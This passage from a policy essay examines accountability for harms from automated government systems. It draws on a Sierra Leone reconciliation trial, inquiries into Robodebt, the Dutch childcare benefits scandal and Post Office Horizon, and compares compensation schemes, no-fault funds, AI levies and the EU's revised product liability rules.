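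The programme increased forgiveness by about 30% of the initial gap between people who had lost a family member in the war, who were less forgiving, and those who had not. Villagers named one another as friends or as people they would turn to for help 11% more often. Membership of parent-teacher associations was 25% higher, and people gave more money and labour to shared projects. A far more expensive aid programme in Sierra Leone, which spent about $100 per household, had shown no such effects. Other attitudes did not change. Villagers still held the fighters responsible for what they had done, and ordinary disputes were as common as before.

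Mental health worsened in the programme villages, where about 11% of people showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, against 8% in the comparison villages, or roughly one extra person in every 35. Depression and anxiety also increased. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by the research network that helped to fund the trial, gives the increases in their prevalence as 47% and 37%. In the working paper, however, those percentages compare the programme's effect with that of being maimed in the war. The programme worsened depression scores by 47% as much as maiming had, and anxiety scores by 37% as much. That is still a grave effect for a programme built around a two-day ceremony, especially since only about 40% of the people surveyed had attended it.

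Both the forgiveness and the distress were still present after 31 months, although these estimates are less precise because they come from only 40 village groups. Cilliers and colleagues suspect that a single intense session brings back memories without the gradual exposure that lets people get used to them, and suggest longer counselling afterwards. Earlier studies compared South Africans who testified to their country's truth commission with others who did not. Because people chose whether to testify, those comparisons could not separate the effect of testifying from the reasons for doing it.

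The trial is strong evidence about relations between neighbours. It tested the effects of a local ceremony held almost ten years after a war, so its results do not show whether an army, a ministry or a company changes its rules after a commission.

### What would carry over to AI

No one seems to have published a proposal for a truth commission on AI harms. The benefits case gives some idea of what one could add.

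Testimony is the most useful part, because it can correct the data from which developers build the next system. Suppose that 3,000 of the 15,680 honest people pay the debt because they are frightened or cannot find their old payslips. The agency's database now lists them as confirmed misreporters. According to these records, the model flagged 10,200 of 22,880 people correctly, or 45%, when the true figure is 7,200, or 31%. A new version trained on the same records will learn to flag more people like them. An auditor who checks the model against the database will not find the error, but a statement-taker could find it by asking people why they paid.

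The Sierra Leone results suggest that a commission should be careful about how it asks people to testify. Testifying about a false accusation of fraud would probably cause less distress than testifying about a massacre, but a commission could still let people write instead of speaking in public, offer counselling afterwards, and make sure that nobody has to testify to get their money back.

Official acknowledgement would also matter to claimants whose families or employers believe they cheated. It would give claimants less than a face-to-face confession at a bonfire, though, because they will probably never meet the engineer who connected the model to the payment software.

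Disclosure in return for protection is harder to apply to AI incidents. Most people in the chain broke no law, so they do not need amnesty. Protection from lawsuits or dismissal might still persuade the programme director who buried the memo to hand it over, but the South African soldiers' response suggests that she would accept only if she expected somebody to find it anyway.

Truth commissions also often follow a change of regime, when the new government has reasons to expose the old one. But in the benefits case, the minister who approved the purchase may still be in office. Canada, which had no such transition, is the closer precedent, so it is more realistic to expect slow progress like Canada's than a quick start like Argentina's.

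A new government inherits the old regime's police files, but an AI commission would need legal power to demand test logs and other records from private firms, some of them abroad. Canada's commission struggled to get documents even from the government that had agreed to its creation. The power to demand records would make an AI commission more like the public inquiries that have examined automated government decisions.

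Finally, truth commissions are designed for abuses that have ended. The benefits model might still be stopping payments while the commission works, and claimants who rely on the agency's payments for rent may not want to testify against it. The commission would need to be able to call for a halt long before its final report. After two years, the agency may also have replaced the model, and advice about the old one would be worthless. A rule that no payment stops merely because a case is under review would still bind the agency when it used a new model, and Latin American governments were more likely to carry out recommendations for legal reform.

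## Three public inquiries into automated systems

Public inquiries can already obtain records from people who would rather withhold them, as an AI truth commission would need to do. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have each held an inquiry into a computer system that harmed thousands of innocent people. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and even there most of the damage came from a rule that people wrote and enforced. The Australian system used simple division, and the British one was accounting software with bugs. The inquiries are still good precedents for AI because each harm involved a long chain of departments, contractors, lawyers and ministers, as in the benefits case.

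### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records usually give only a yearly total. From 2015 the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared tax records with the income people had reported. If the two did not match and the person could not produce old payslips, the system spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows $26,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, even though she owes nothing.

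Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year when staff raised them. It did not use machine learning. BTW Media points out that the scheme consisted of rules, data matching and ordinary administration, and that income averaging was older than the software. Automation sped up this shortcut and left recipients to disprove the resulting debts.

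The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded in a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, that averages could not prove a debt. The royal commission came after the 2022 election brought in a new government with no reason to protect the scheme.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, headed the Robodebt Royal Commission and had the legal powers that the American cyber board lacked. According to the commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, she issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence over 303 hours.

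Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The documents showed that nearly every safeguard had failed. In late 2014 lawyers in the department responsible for welfare law advised that averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached cabinet did not mention this. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote that averaging could not support a debt. The department left that advice in draft and continued the scheme.

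The tribunal that hears benefit appeals also found Robodebt debts unlawful in about 210 first-level rulings, Carney reports, and the government appealed none of them. First-level hearings were private, and each ruling helped only the person who had complained. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that ended the whole scheme, and Holmes found that the department had avoided appealing for that reason. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of the published reports.

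### The sealed chapter

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a separate chapter and asked the government to keep it sealed to avoid prejudicing later trials. She sent some names to the federal police, some to the Public Service Commission and six to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The six were five senior officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister.

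The Public Service Commission completed 16 investigations and found that 12 people had broken the service's code of conduct, according to BTW Media. The findings concerned employment duties, and an employer has few ways to penalise people who have already left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission was slower. In 2024 it decided not to investigate the six. It reconsidered after its inspector found that its head, who knew one of them professionally, had not kept far enough away from that decision. The commission opened an investigation in April 2025, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran Centrelink, had intentionally misled the welfare-policy department while officials prepared the 2015 cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the welfare-policy department,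 had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Holmes had referred Morrison for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled, but the investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading.

Nobody will stand trial, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case, partly because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. Truth commissions and aviation investigators also rely on people speaking because their words will not convict them. Here, this approach produced a clear public account of who misled whom, but no prosecution. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, one recipient, Felicity de Somerville, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing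 but not surprising". Centrelink had taken $11,500 from her account without warning. The government released the sealed chapter the day after the corruption findings.

Holmes and the later investigators named the offices, dates and people involved in Robodebt, so Thompson's complaint about the September 11 commission does not apply to it. They also found that its structure would have produced unlawful debts even if Withnell and Wilson had been honest in those two exchanges. The same agency can have both a programme director with a buried memo and badly designed payment software.

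### What the government did with the recommendations

Holmes made 57 recommendations by her own count, while the government counted 56 and a "closing observation". The government rejected the closing observation, which called for an end to the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, and refused to amend the law, The New Daily (2023) reported. It accepted the other 56, some of them only in principle. Within a year it had fully implemented 28, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*.

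Several of these changes closely match particular failures. Anyone proposing a new policy to cabinet must now state whether it needs a change in the law. Under current guidance to government lawyers, nobody may disregard legal advice because it is a draft, or leave it unfinished because it is unwelcome. A 2025 act requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations. Holmes had traced how each piece of information got lost, so she could say which rule would have helped pass it on. When the anti-corruption investigators finished, they made no recommendations because they thought these changes should be enough.

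It is less clear that the new rules work. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the employment department had not brought its automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments into line with the law. Carney finds many of the old causes in that report, including a weak legal branch, poor coordination with the agency running the system, and slow correction of known problems. The new tribunal can now publish its rulings and must tell ministers about systemic faults. By July 2025 it had published about 100 social security decisions, though it had finished more than 4,300 such cases in roughly its first nine months.

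Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 matter most for AI. In 17.1 Holmes asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. She said agencies should give people a clear way to have an automated decision reviewed, explain on their websites how the process works, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. In 17.2 she asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

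The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. Holmes had written only that it "should consider" the changes, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) shows that the government promised no more than that. It could therefore keep its promise without passing a law.

In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper and met 46 organisations. Carney objects that the paper neglected the question of who would monitor and enforce the framework, and that it treated openness about algorithms as something to balance against business secrets, a limit Holmes had not set. After the May 2025 election the government prioritised productivity, and its Productivity Commission recommended pausing plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. The official update of March 2026 still listed both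 recommendations as ongoing, according to BTW Media.

In July 2026 the government announced five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. One was a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General. Holmes had asked for such a framework three years earlier. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to put both recommendations into law. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies disclose where they use automation, give people a quick review, and require a human with the power to overrule the system in high-risk decisions. OPAX's summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists compulsory risk assessments and a general ban on automating decisions that call for discretion.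 Bills from outside the government seldom pass unless the government adopts them.

Agencies could carry out part of Recommendation 17.1 of Australia's Robodebt royal commission without a new law, by publishing information on their websites. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that had authority to use automated decisions. Four disclosed that they used them, and none had published guidelines on how they did so.

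### The tool that assessors could not overrule

In November 2025 the health department made a new Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors visit an older person and record their condition, and the tool then determines which level of funded support the person gets. Assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong, even if they had decades of experience. iTnews reports many cases in which the tool lowered the support level of people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse.

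By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating. This number does not give an error rate, since some people with wrong results will not have asked for a review and some who did will have had correct results. The Senate passed a bill requiring such tools to support the assessors' judgement, not replace it. The government then allowed overrides, but only where the result is "clearly incorrect", according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

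The ministers who approved this tool belonged to the government that had set up the royal commission, accepted its recommendations and repeatedly condemned Robodebt. Holmes had written that human judgement was vital in this kind of service. But nearly all the changes after her report applied to the welfare department, Centrelink's parent agency and the way proposals reach cabinet. The aged-care tool came from a different department and rested on a lawful policy, so a rule about disclosing legal advice would not have caught it. The framework in recommendation 17.1 was the one meant to cover every department, but it did not exist. A second bill before parliament in 2026 would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the disability insurance scheme.

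Carney doubts that even a good framework would be enough, because governments design savings measures in the secrecy of the budget process, where nobody is likely to test them first on the people they affect. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* makes the related point that the findings against Withnell and Wilson will not repair the system they worked in.

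### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had given them high scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

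The decisions made after the check did more damage than the score. Parents had to pay a small share of childcare costs themselves. If childcare cost €13,000 a year, the benefit covered €12,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share, a proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit by about €185. The tax administration demanded the whole €12,000 back, and for years the courts agreed that the law required this. Its fraud team also stopped payments to all the clients of a childminding agency it suspected, which required no algorithm. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt.

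Parliament investigated twice, through committees of members that can question witnesses under oath and demand documents. Because parliament had passed the harsh law, it was partly judging its own work. The first committee held a short inquiry, with two weeks of hearings in November 2020, and published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December. It concluded that the scheme had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and held ministers, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. A second committee held a full parliamentary inquiry into about thirty years of policy against benefit fraud. In *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), it again blamed all three branches of the state and warned that a similar scandal could still happen.

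Spreading blame over lawmakers, ministers and judges could have been a way of blaming nobody. The evidence was more specific than that. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, had written a memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of several hundred parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament first saw the memo in October 2020. It is very nearly the buried memo of the benefits case. (In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for repairing the damage.)

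A junior finance minister resigned over the scandal in 2019. In January 2021 the leader of the Labour party, a former social affairs minister, stepped down, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won that election and stayed in office until 2024, which fits Thompson's observation that leaders who accept full responsibility seldom suffer much for it. Also in January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal case because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution and they saw no evidence of crimes by individual officials. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another.

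The worst practices ended before either committee reported. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019, after pressure from parents' lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament. A 2020 law allowed exceptions for hardship, and the tax administration switched off the risk model the same year.

The first report did change how the Dutch government shares information. It found that ministers kept parliament poorly informed, and in 2021 ministers began sending parliament the civil servants' memos behind their decisions. Australia's government refused to do the same with cabinet documents. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses, and in 2023 the Data Protection Authority got a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The register and the unit resemble Holmes's recommendations 17.1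 and 17.2, though registration was voluntary at first.

The larger reforms are slow. Successive governments promised to replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers, but the start date moved from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2029. The second committee wanted judges to be able to test laws against the constitution, which the constitution forbids. Amending it requires votes in parliament both before and after an election.

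The Dutch agency that pays student grants is a clearer sign that the lesson did not spread. It chose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home by using a risk profile, a simple set of rules about age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. The profile selected students with a migrant background far more often than others. The agency kept using it for two and a half years after *Unprecedented Injustice*, until journalists exposed it in June 2023. As in Australia, an inquiry into one agency had little effect on another that had not yet caused a scandal.

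### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Local subpostmasters ran most branches as self-employed contractors and were personally liable for missing money. Bugs made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem, and many subpostmasters covered the shortfalls with their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office had investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself, although it was also the alleged victim.

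Horizon kept accounts, which people treated as proof, but it made no predictions or decisions. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and subpostmasters had no access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

In 2020 the government set up an inquiry without legal powers, and the subpostmasters' main campaign group refused to take part. In June 2021 ministers converted it into a statutory inquiry under the 2005 act, which allowed its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, to compel evidence. He held hearings from 2022 to 2024 and heard nearly 300 witnesses, who kept the right not to incriminate themselves. A former Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped to convict subpostmasters asked for immunity. Williams declined to seek it for him, but the engineer still gave evidence over four days.

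In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, warned in writing that the engineer had not told the courts in his earlier evidence about bugs he knew of in Horizon. The Post Office soon wound down its prosecutions. It did not tell the people already convicted about Clarke's advice, and they learned of it through their appeals in 2020.

Williams published Volume 1 of his report in July 2025. It covers what happened to the victims and how the government and the Post Office have compensated them. He wrote that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false shortfalls. Almost all of his 19 recommendations concern payments to victims. He left the design of Horizon, the prosecutions and the responsibility of particular people to the rest of the report, so 26 years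 after Horizon was introduced there was still no official finding on who was to blame.

By mid-2025 a national police team was investigating seven suspects, with dozens of other people under consideration, for possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. The team was also waiting to study Williams's final findings before sending files to prosecutors, and did not expect a trial before 2027. In the meantime, the most visible sanction on an individual was that the former chief executive, Paula Vennells, lost her CBE, a British honour.

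Much of what changed for subpostmasters came from outside the inquiry. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024, after a television drama about the case caused public anger that two years of hearings had not. The legal presumption that computers work correctly matters for AI because defendants will find it even harder to show that a learned model malfunctioned. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Post Office branches were still using Horizon when Williams published the first volume of his report.

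### What the three cases have in common

Each inquiry or court case turned up a lawyer's written warning that the people in charge had received and set aside.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Fixed rules | Machine learning to select files, fixed rules to recover money | Accounting software |
| Lawyer's warning | Late 2014 | March 2017 | July 2013 |
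| Main harm ended | November 2019 | 2019–20 | About 2015 (prosecutions) |
| Inquiry reported | July 2023 | December 2020, February 2024 | July 2025 (first volume) |
| Officials convicted | None | None | None by mid-2025 |

These warnings weaken the claim that nobody could have known, which Matthias's argument about learning machines might otherwise support. They also make it hard to classify such cases as either structural failures or the fault of individuals. Somebody ignored each warning, but in each organisation a single manager or office could do so because no rule sent the advice to anyone who could stop the system. Holmes's reforms on legal advice address the lack of such a rule, and they would do some good even if managers were dishonest.

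The first full report came almost four years after the warning in the Dutch case, more than eight years after it for Robodebt and at least twelve for Horizon. It was mostly courts, along with journalists and the victims' lawyers, that stopped the harm, not the inquiries. By the time an inquiry reported, many of the responsible officials had retired or moved on, and memories had faded. Delays like these would be worse for an inquiry into an AI company. The inquiry would need an order to preserve old models and logs on its first day, and somebody would have to know by then that there was something to preserve.

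Case histories can link a finding to a change more firmly than counts of accepted recommendations can. The Australian guidance on draft legal advice exists because of one draft from 2018, and few other explanations are plausible. But case histories cannot show that the guidance prevents anything. The aged-care tool and the Dutch student grants are also evidence that changes in one agency do not reach other agencies.

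The three scandals are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 20 out of 100 harmful systems involve a concealed warning. Concealment makes headlines, so governments hold inquiries into 10 of those 20 systems but only 4 of the other 80. Then 10 of the 14 inquiries (71%) would find a concealed warning, although only 20% of the systems involved one. A reader of inquiry reports would greatly overestimate how often AI incidents have a culprit.

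Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without anyone looking at the file. The state never held a public inquiry like these, but claimants sued in federal court. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed that its software would no longer decide on its own that somebody had committed fraud.

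## Redress schemes and what they paid

Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have together paid billions to people harmed by Robodebt, the Dutch childcare scandal and Horizon. The payment records are exact, and Britain publishes its own monthly. The payments matter to the victims whether or not anything else changes. They could also influence how people build the next system, if the cost affects those who make design decisions.

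### What a scheme has to settle

In the benefits case, the agency could search its database for people the model flagged and investigators later cleared, and pay them without waiting for applications. But the search would miss the 3,000 honest people the database lists as misreporters. Inviting applications instead would reach only those who hear of the scheme and realise that it concerns them. Many people never learn that an algorithm played a part in a decision. Pittsburgh began using a crime-prediction algorithm in February 2017, and the public found out in October 2018 from a paper by university researchers.

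The scheme also has to decide how much to pay. Suppose that 14,000 of the 15,680 people lost about 1,000 each in late fees and loans, and the other 1,680 lost their homes, at a cost of 30,000 each. Assessing a claim costs 1,500. If the scheme assesses everyone, it pays out 64.4 million and spends 23.5 million on assessment, or 87.9 million in all. If it offers everyone a flat 2,000 and assesses only the 1,680 who refuse, it spends 28 million on flat payments and 52.9 million on assessing and compensating the rest, or 80.9 million in all. The flat offer costs less and most people get their money much sooner, although they get about twice what they lost.

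Schemes differ in whether people who refuse the flat sum can return to it if their individual assessment goes badly. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), subpostmasters in the two largest schemes who ask for an assessment can still switch to the fixed sum within three months of the first assessed offer. Dutch parents who claim for further losses, such as a lost home or job, cannot return to the flat offer once they choose an individual calculation and may end up with less, according to a junior minister's letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The British rule costs more because claimants risk nothing by trying, while the Dutch rule deters people with weak claims but presumably also cautious people with strong ones.

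Courts normally require claimants to prove both the loss and its cause. The benefits agency caused harm partly by demanding payslips from three years ago, and a redress office that demanded the same payslips would repeat that harm. In the Dutch flat-rate routes, parents only have to show that their losses are plausible, sometimes with supporting documents and sometimes with just an explanation.

Claimants may also need a lawyer to tell them whether an offer is fair. The chair of the Horizon inquiry wanted the state to pay for legal advice before subpostmasters chose between the fixed sum and an assessment. The government replied that there were too few lawyers to do this before the scheme closed, and offered instead to fund advice for people who wanted to appeal after accepting.

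Whoever pays usually wants claimants to give up the right to sue. This is reasonable once the facts are known, but an early waiver can keep the facts hidden. The Post Office ran a mediation scheme for subpostmasters years before the High Court ruled on its Horizon software. If the scheme had paid them enough to settle, a judge might never have examined the software.

### The Netherlands

Dutch parents generally had until the end of 2023 to apply. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report, records 69,577 applications. By the end of 2025 the redress office had assessed 69,218 of them and recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

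A recognised parent gets back the benefit they wrongly lost, plus 25% of that sum for financial damage and €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the decision. If the total is below €30,000, the office raises it to €30,000. For example, a parent who wrongly lost €12,000 and whose problems lasted ten years would be due €12,000 + €3,000 + €10,000 = €25,000, and would therefore receive €30,000. About 60% of recognised parents received this minimum. The average payment was roughly €40,400, and nearly 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

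The junior minister's written answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), put these payments at just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. That total is rounded, and multiplying the average of €40,418 per parent by the 43,674 parents it covers gives €1.77 billion.

The office first did a quick check, then a fuller assessment in which parents told their story. The fuller assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick check had missed, about a third of all recognised victims.

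The fuller assessment also made errors in parents' favour. Officials believed the tax administration had kept no proper record of the letters it sent before 2017, so if a parent said a letter had never arrived and no copy turned up, the office accepted the parent's account. Some staff doubted that so many letters had gone missing. In the summer of 2024 the office learned of a register of letters sent and replies received. The junior minister, Sandra Palmen (who wrote the 2017 memo), chose not to reopen earlier decisions. Reopening them would have put families through another investigation by the state that had wronged them, but leaving them in place means some people may have kept money they would not otherwise have received. Palmen says nobody can tell how many without reassessing each case.

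The operation has also been slow. Courts set the office 17,937 deadlines for deciding individual cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. By the end of 2025 the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, all from the general budget, which was four times the basic compensation. The rest went on administration and other measures, such as paying off parents' debts, compensating their children and supporting families through local councils.

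### The Post Office

The British government runs separate schemes for different groups of subpostmasters. Its *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports total payments of about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Paid | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who had false shortfalls | £1,026m | 12,260 of 14,609 |
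| Appeals from that scheme | People who dispute its offers | £17m | 26 of 120 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the High Court case without convictions | £235m | 457 of 486 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | £319m | 505 of 535 |
| Overturned Convictions scheme | People whose convictions the courts quashed | £68m | Closed in June 2025 |

*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that total redress paid had passed £1.7 billion by late October, with 87% of claims settled. People the Post Office wrongly prosecuted have until summer 2027 to apply.

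The 555 claimants who proved in the High Court that the Post Office's software was faulty needed a scheme of their own because they had received very little from their settlement. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but bringing the case had cost about £46 million, which left roughly £21,000 for each claimant.

The later schemes treated many claimants as opponents. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, found that the lawyers' approach to offers was too legalistic and too often failed to give subpostmasters the benefit of the doubt. He also found that the Post Office could not escape responsibility by blaming its lawyers, who were acting on its instructions. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) quotes Jo Hamilton, who had been wrongly convicted, telling MPs, "It's almost like you are a criminal all over again." The government's *Post Office Horizon redress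 legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that the legal costs of running the schemes had reached £126.1 million by that date, or 8% of the redress paid. This does not include the claimants' own legal fees.

Payments sped up greatly once fixed sums became common. When the present government took office in 2024, only about 2,500 subpostmasters had final settlements. Since then, more than 9,300 people in the Shortfall Scheme have received fixed sums, generally £75,000 each. Earlier claimants who had settled for less received top-ups, which cost another £120 million.

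Publicity about Horizon also led people who had used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, to come forward. A separate scheme for them had paid over £8.5 million by the end of July, according to the *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

### Robodebt

The Australian government refunded the debts it had collected, about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, and cancelled the rest, without setting up a redress scheme of this kind. Most recipients did not have to apply, because the agency already knew who had paid what. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million for roughly 400,000 people, or about A$280 each before legal costs.

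The claimants had also alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but at that stage they had little evidence. The royal commission then published the legal advice that officials had set aside. The claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, four times the earlier compensation. The commission had no power to award compensation, so the claimants still needed a class action to get it.

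### Funds that pay without fault

In all three scandals, the payments came after a long fight over responsibility. A no-fault fund collects money before harm occurs and pays without anyone having to establish who was careless.

The American vaccine injury programme began in 1988. Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine, often with weak evidence that it had caused the injury, had driven most manufacturers out of the market, and Congress feared shortages. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund that has paid out more than $5 billion.

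Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but they must connect the injury to the vaccine. A table makes this easier by listing recognised injuries and the time within which each must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For injuries outside the table, the claimant must prove the connection with medical evidence before a special master, a kind of judge. The fund usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if a reasonable claim fails. Claimants must go through the programme before suing a manufacturer over a covered vaccine, and they lose the right to sue if they accept an award.

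The Vaccine Injury Table depends on decades of medical research. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the special masters rejected the test cases in 2009 and 2010 because the scientific evidence did not support them.

Since 1974, New Zealand's scheme has covered almost everyone injured in an accident. It pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings, and injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies, and taxes fund cover for people without jobs. Because being injured is enough to trigger payment, the scheme rarely needs to find out whose product or decision caused the injury. But it excludes purely financial losses and most psychological harm that does not come from a physical injury, so someone who became depressed after an AI model stopped her benefits would probably get nothing.

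### A levy on AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of a dose on which to charge a levy. The levy could fall on the developer's revenue, on each decision the system makes, or on the organisation using it. Taxpayers would pay if that organisation were a public agency, while a flat rate charged to the developer would give it little reason to improve the product.

Suppose ten developers each sell a model that scores 400,000 claimants, of whom 392,000 are honest. Nine of the models wrongly flag 1% of the honest claimants, or 3,920 each, and the tenth wrongly flags 4%, or 15,680. A fund pays 2,000 to each of the 50,960 victims, about 102 million in total, and charges every developer the same 10.2 million. If the tenth developer reduced its error rate to 1%, the fund would save 23.5 million, but the developer's own bill would fall by only 2.35 million. The developer would therefore not make an improvement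 that cost 5 million, although it would if each developer paid for its own errors.

Levies that reflect risk are possible but politically awkward. New Zealand has charged employers in dangerous industries higher levies, and from 2015 it also charged owners of safer cars less. The government dropped the car discount in 2019, partly because it penalised people who could only afford old cars.

Published proposals for AI take different views of who should pay:

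- In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for victims whom the insurance did not cover.
- In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed a smaller role for funds, mainly to pay people harmed by technology that was uninsured or that nobody could identify.
- The American legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed, also in 2019, that the manufacturers of highly automated cars should pay for all injuries arising from their operation through a fund that would replace lawsuits.
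- In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers, and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk.

Causation is easiest to establish under Abraham and Rabin's fund, because the only question is whether the car was involved. A table of AI injuries could work the same way where a logged decision comes just before a measurable loss. For the benefits case, an entry might be "payment stopped within 30 days of a high score". But 7,200 of the 22,880 people the model flagged had misreported something. A fund that paid 2,000 to everyone who matched the entry would give those 7,200 people 14.4 million, unless somebody checked the files again. Legislators might accept that, as the Dutch government did with the missing letters.

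Many AI harms do not fit a table. A job applicant rejected by a model can't show that a human would have hired her. Someone who becomes suicidal after months of talking to a chatbot may have been ill before, and nobody has the medical research needed to set a time limit.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union has focused on liability instead of a fund. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's own servers, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from a defective product.

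The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This directly addresses Matthias's example of the learning lift, although the directive would not compensate an executive for missing a meeting.

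The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. In the benefits case, it would not cover the stopped payments, though a claimant diagnosed with depression might have a claim against the developer or the integrator. The Commission proposed a second directive to help people sue over other harms from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

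### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

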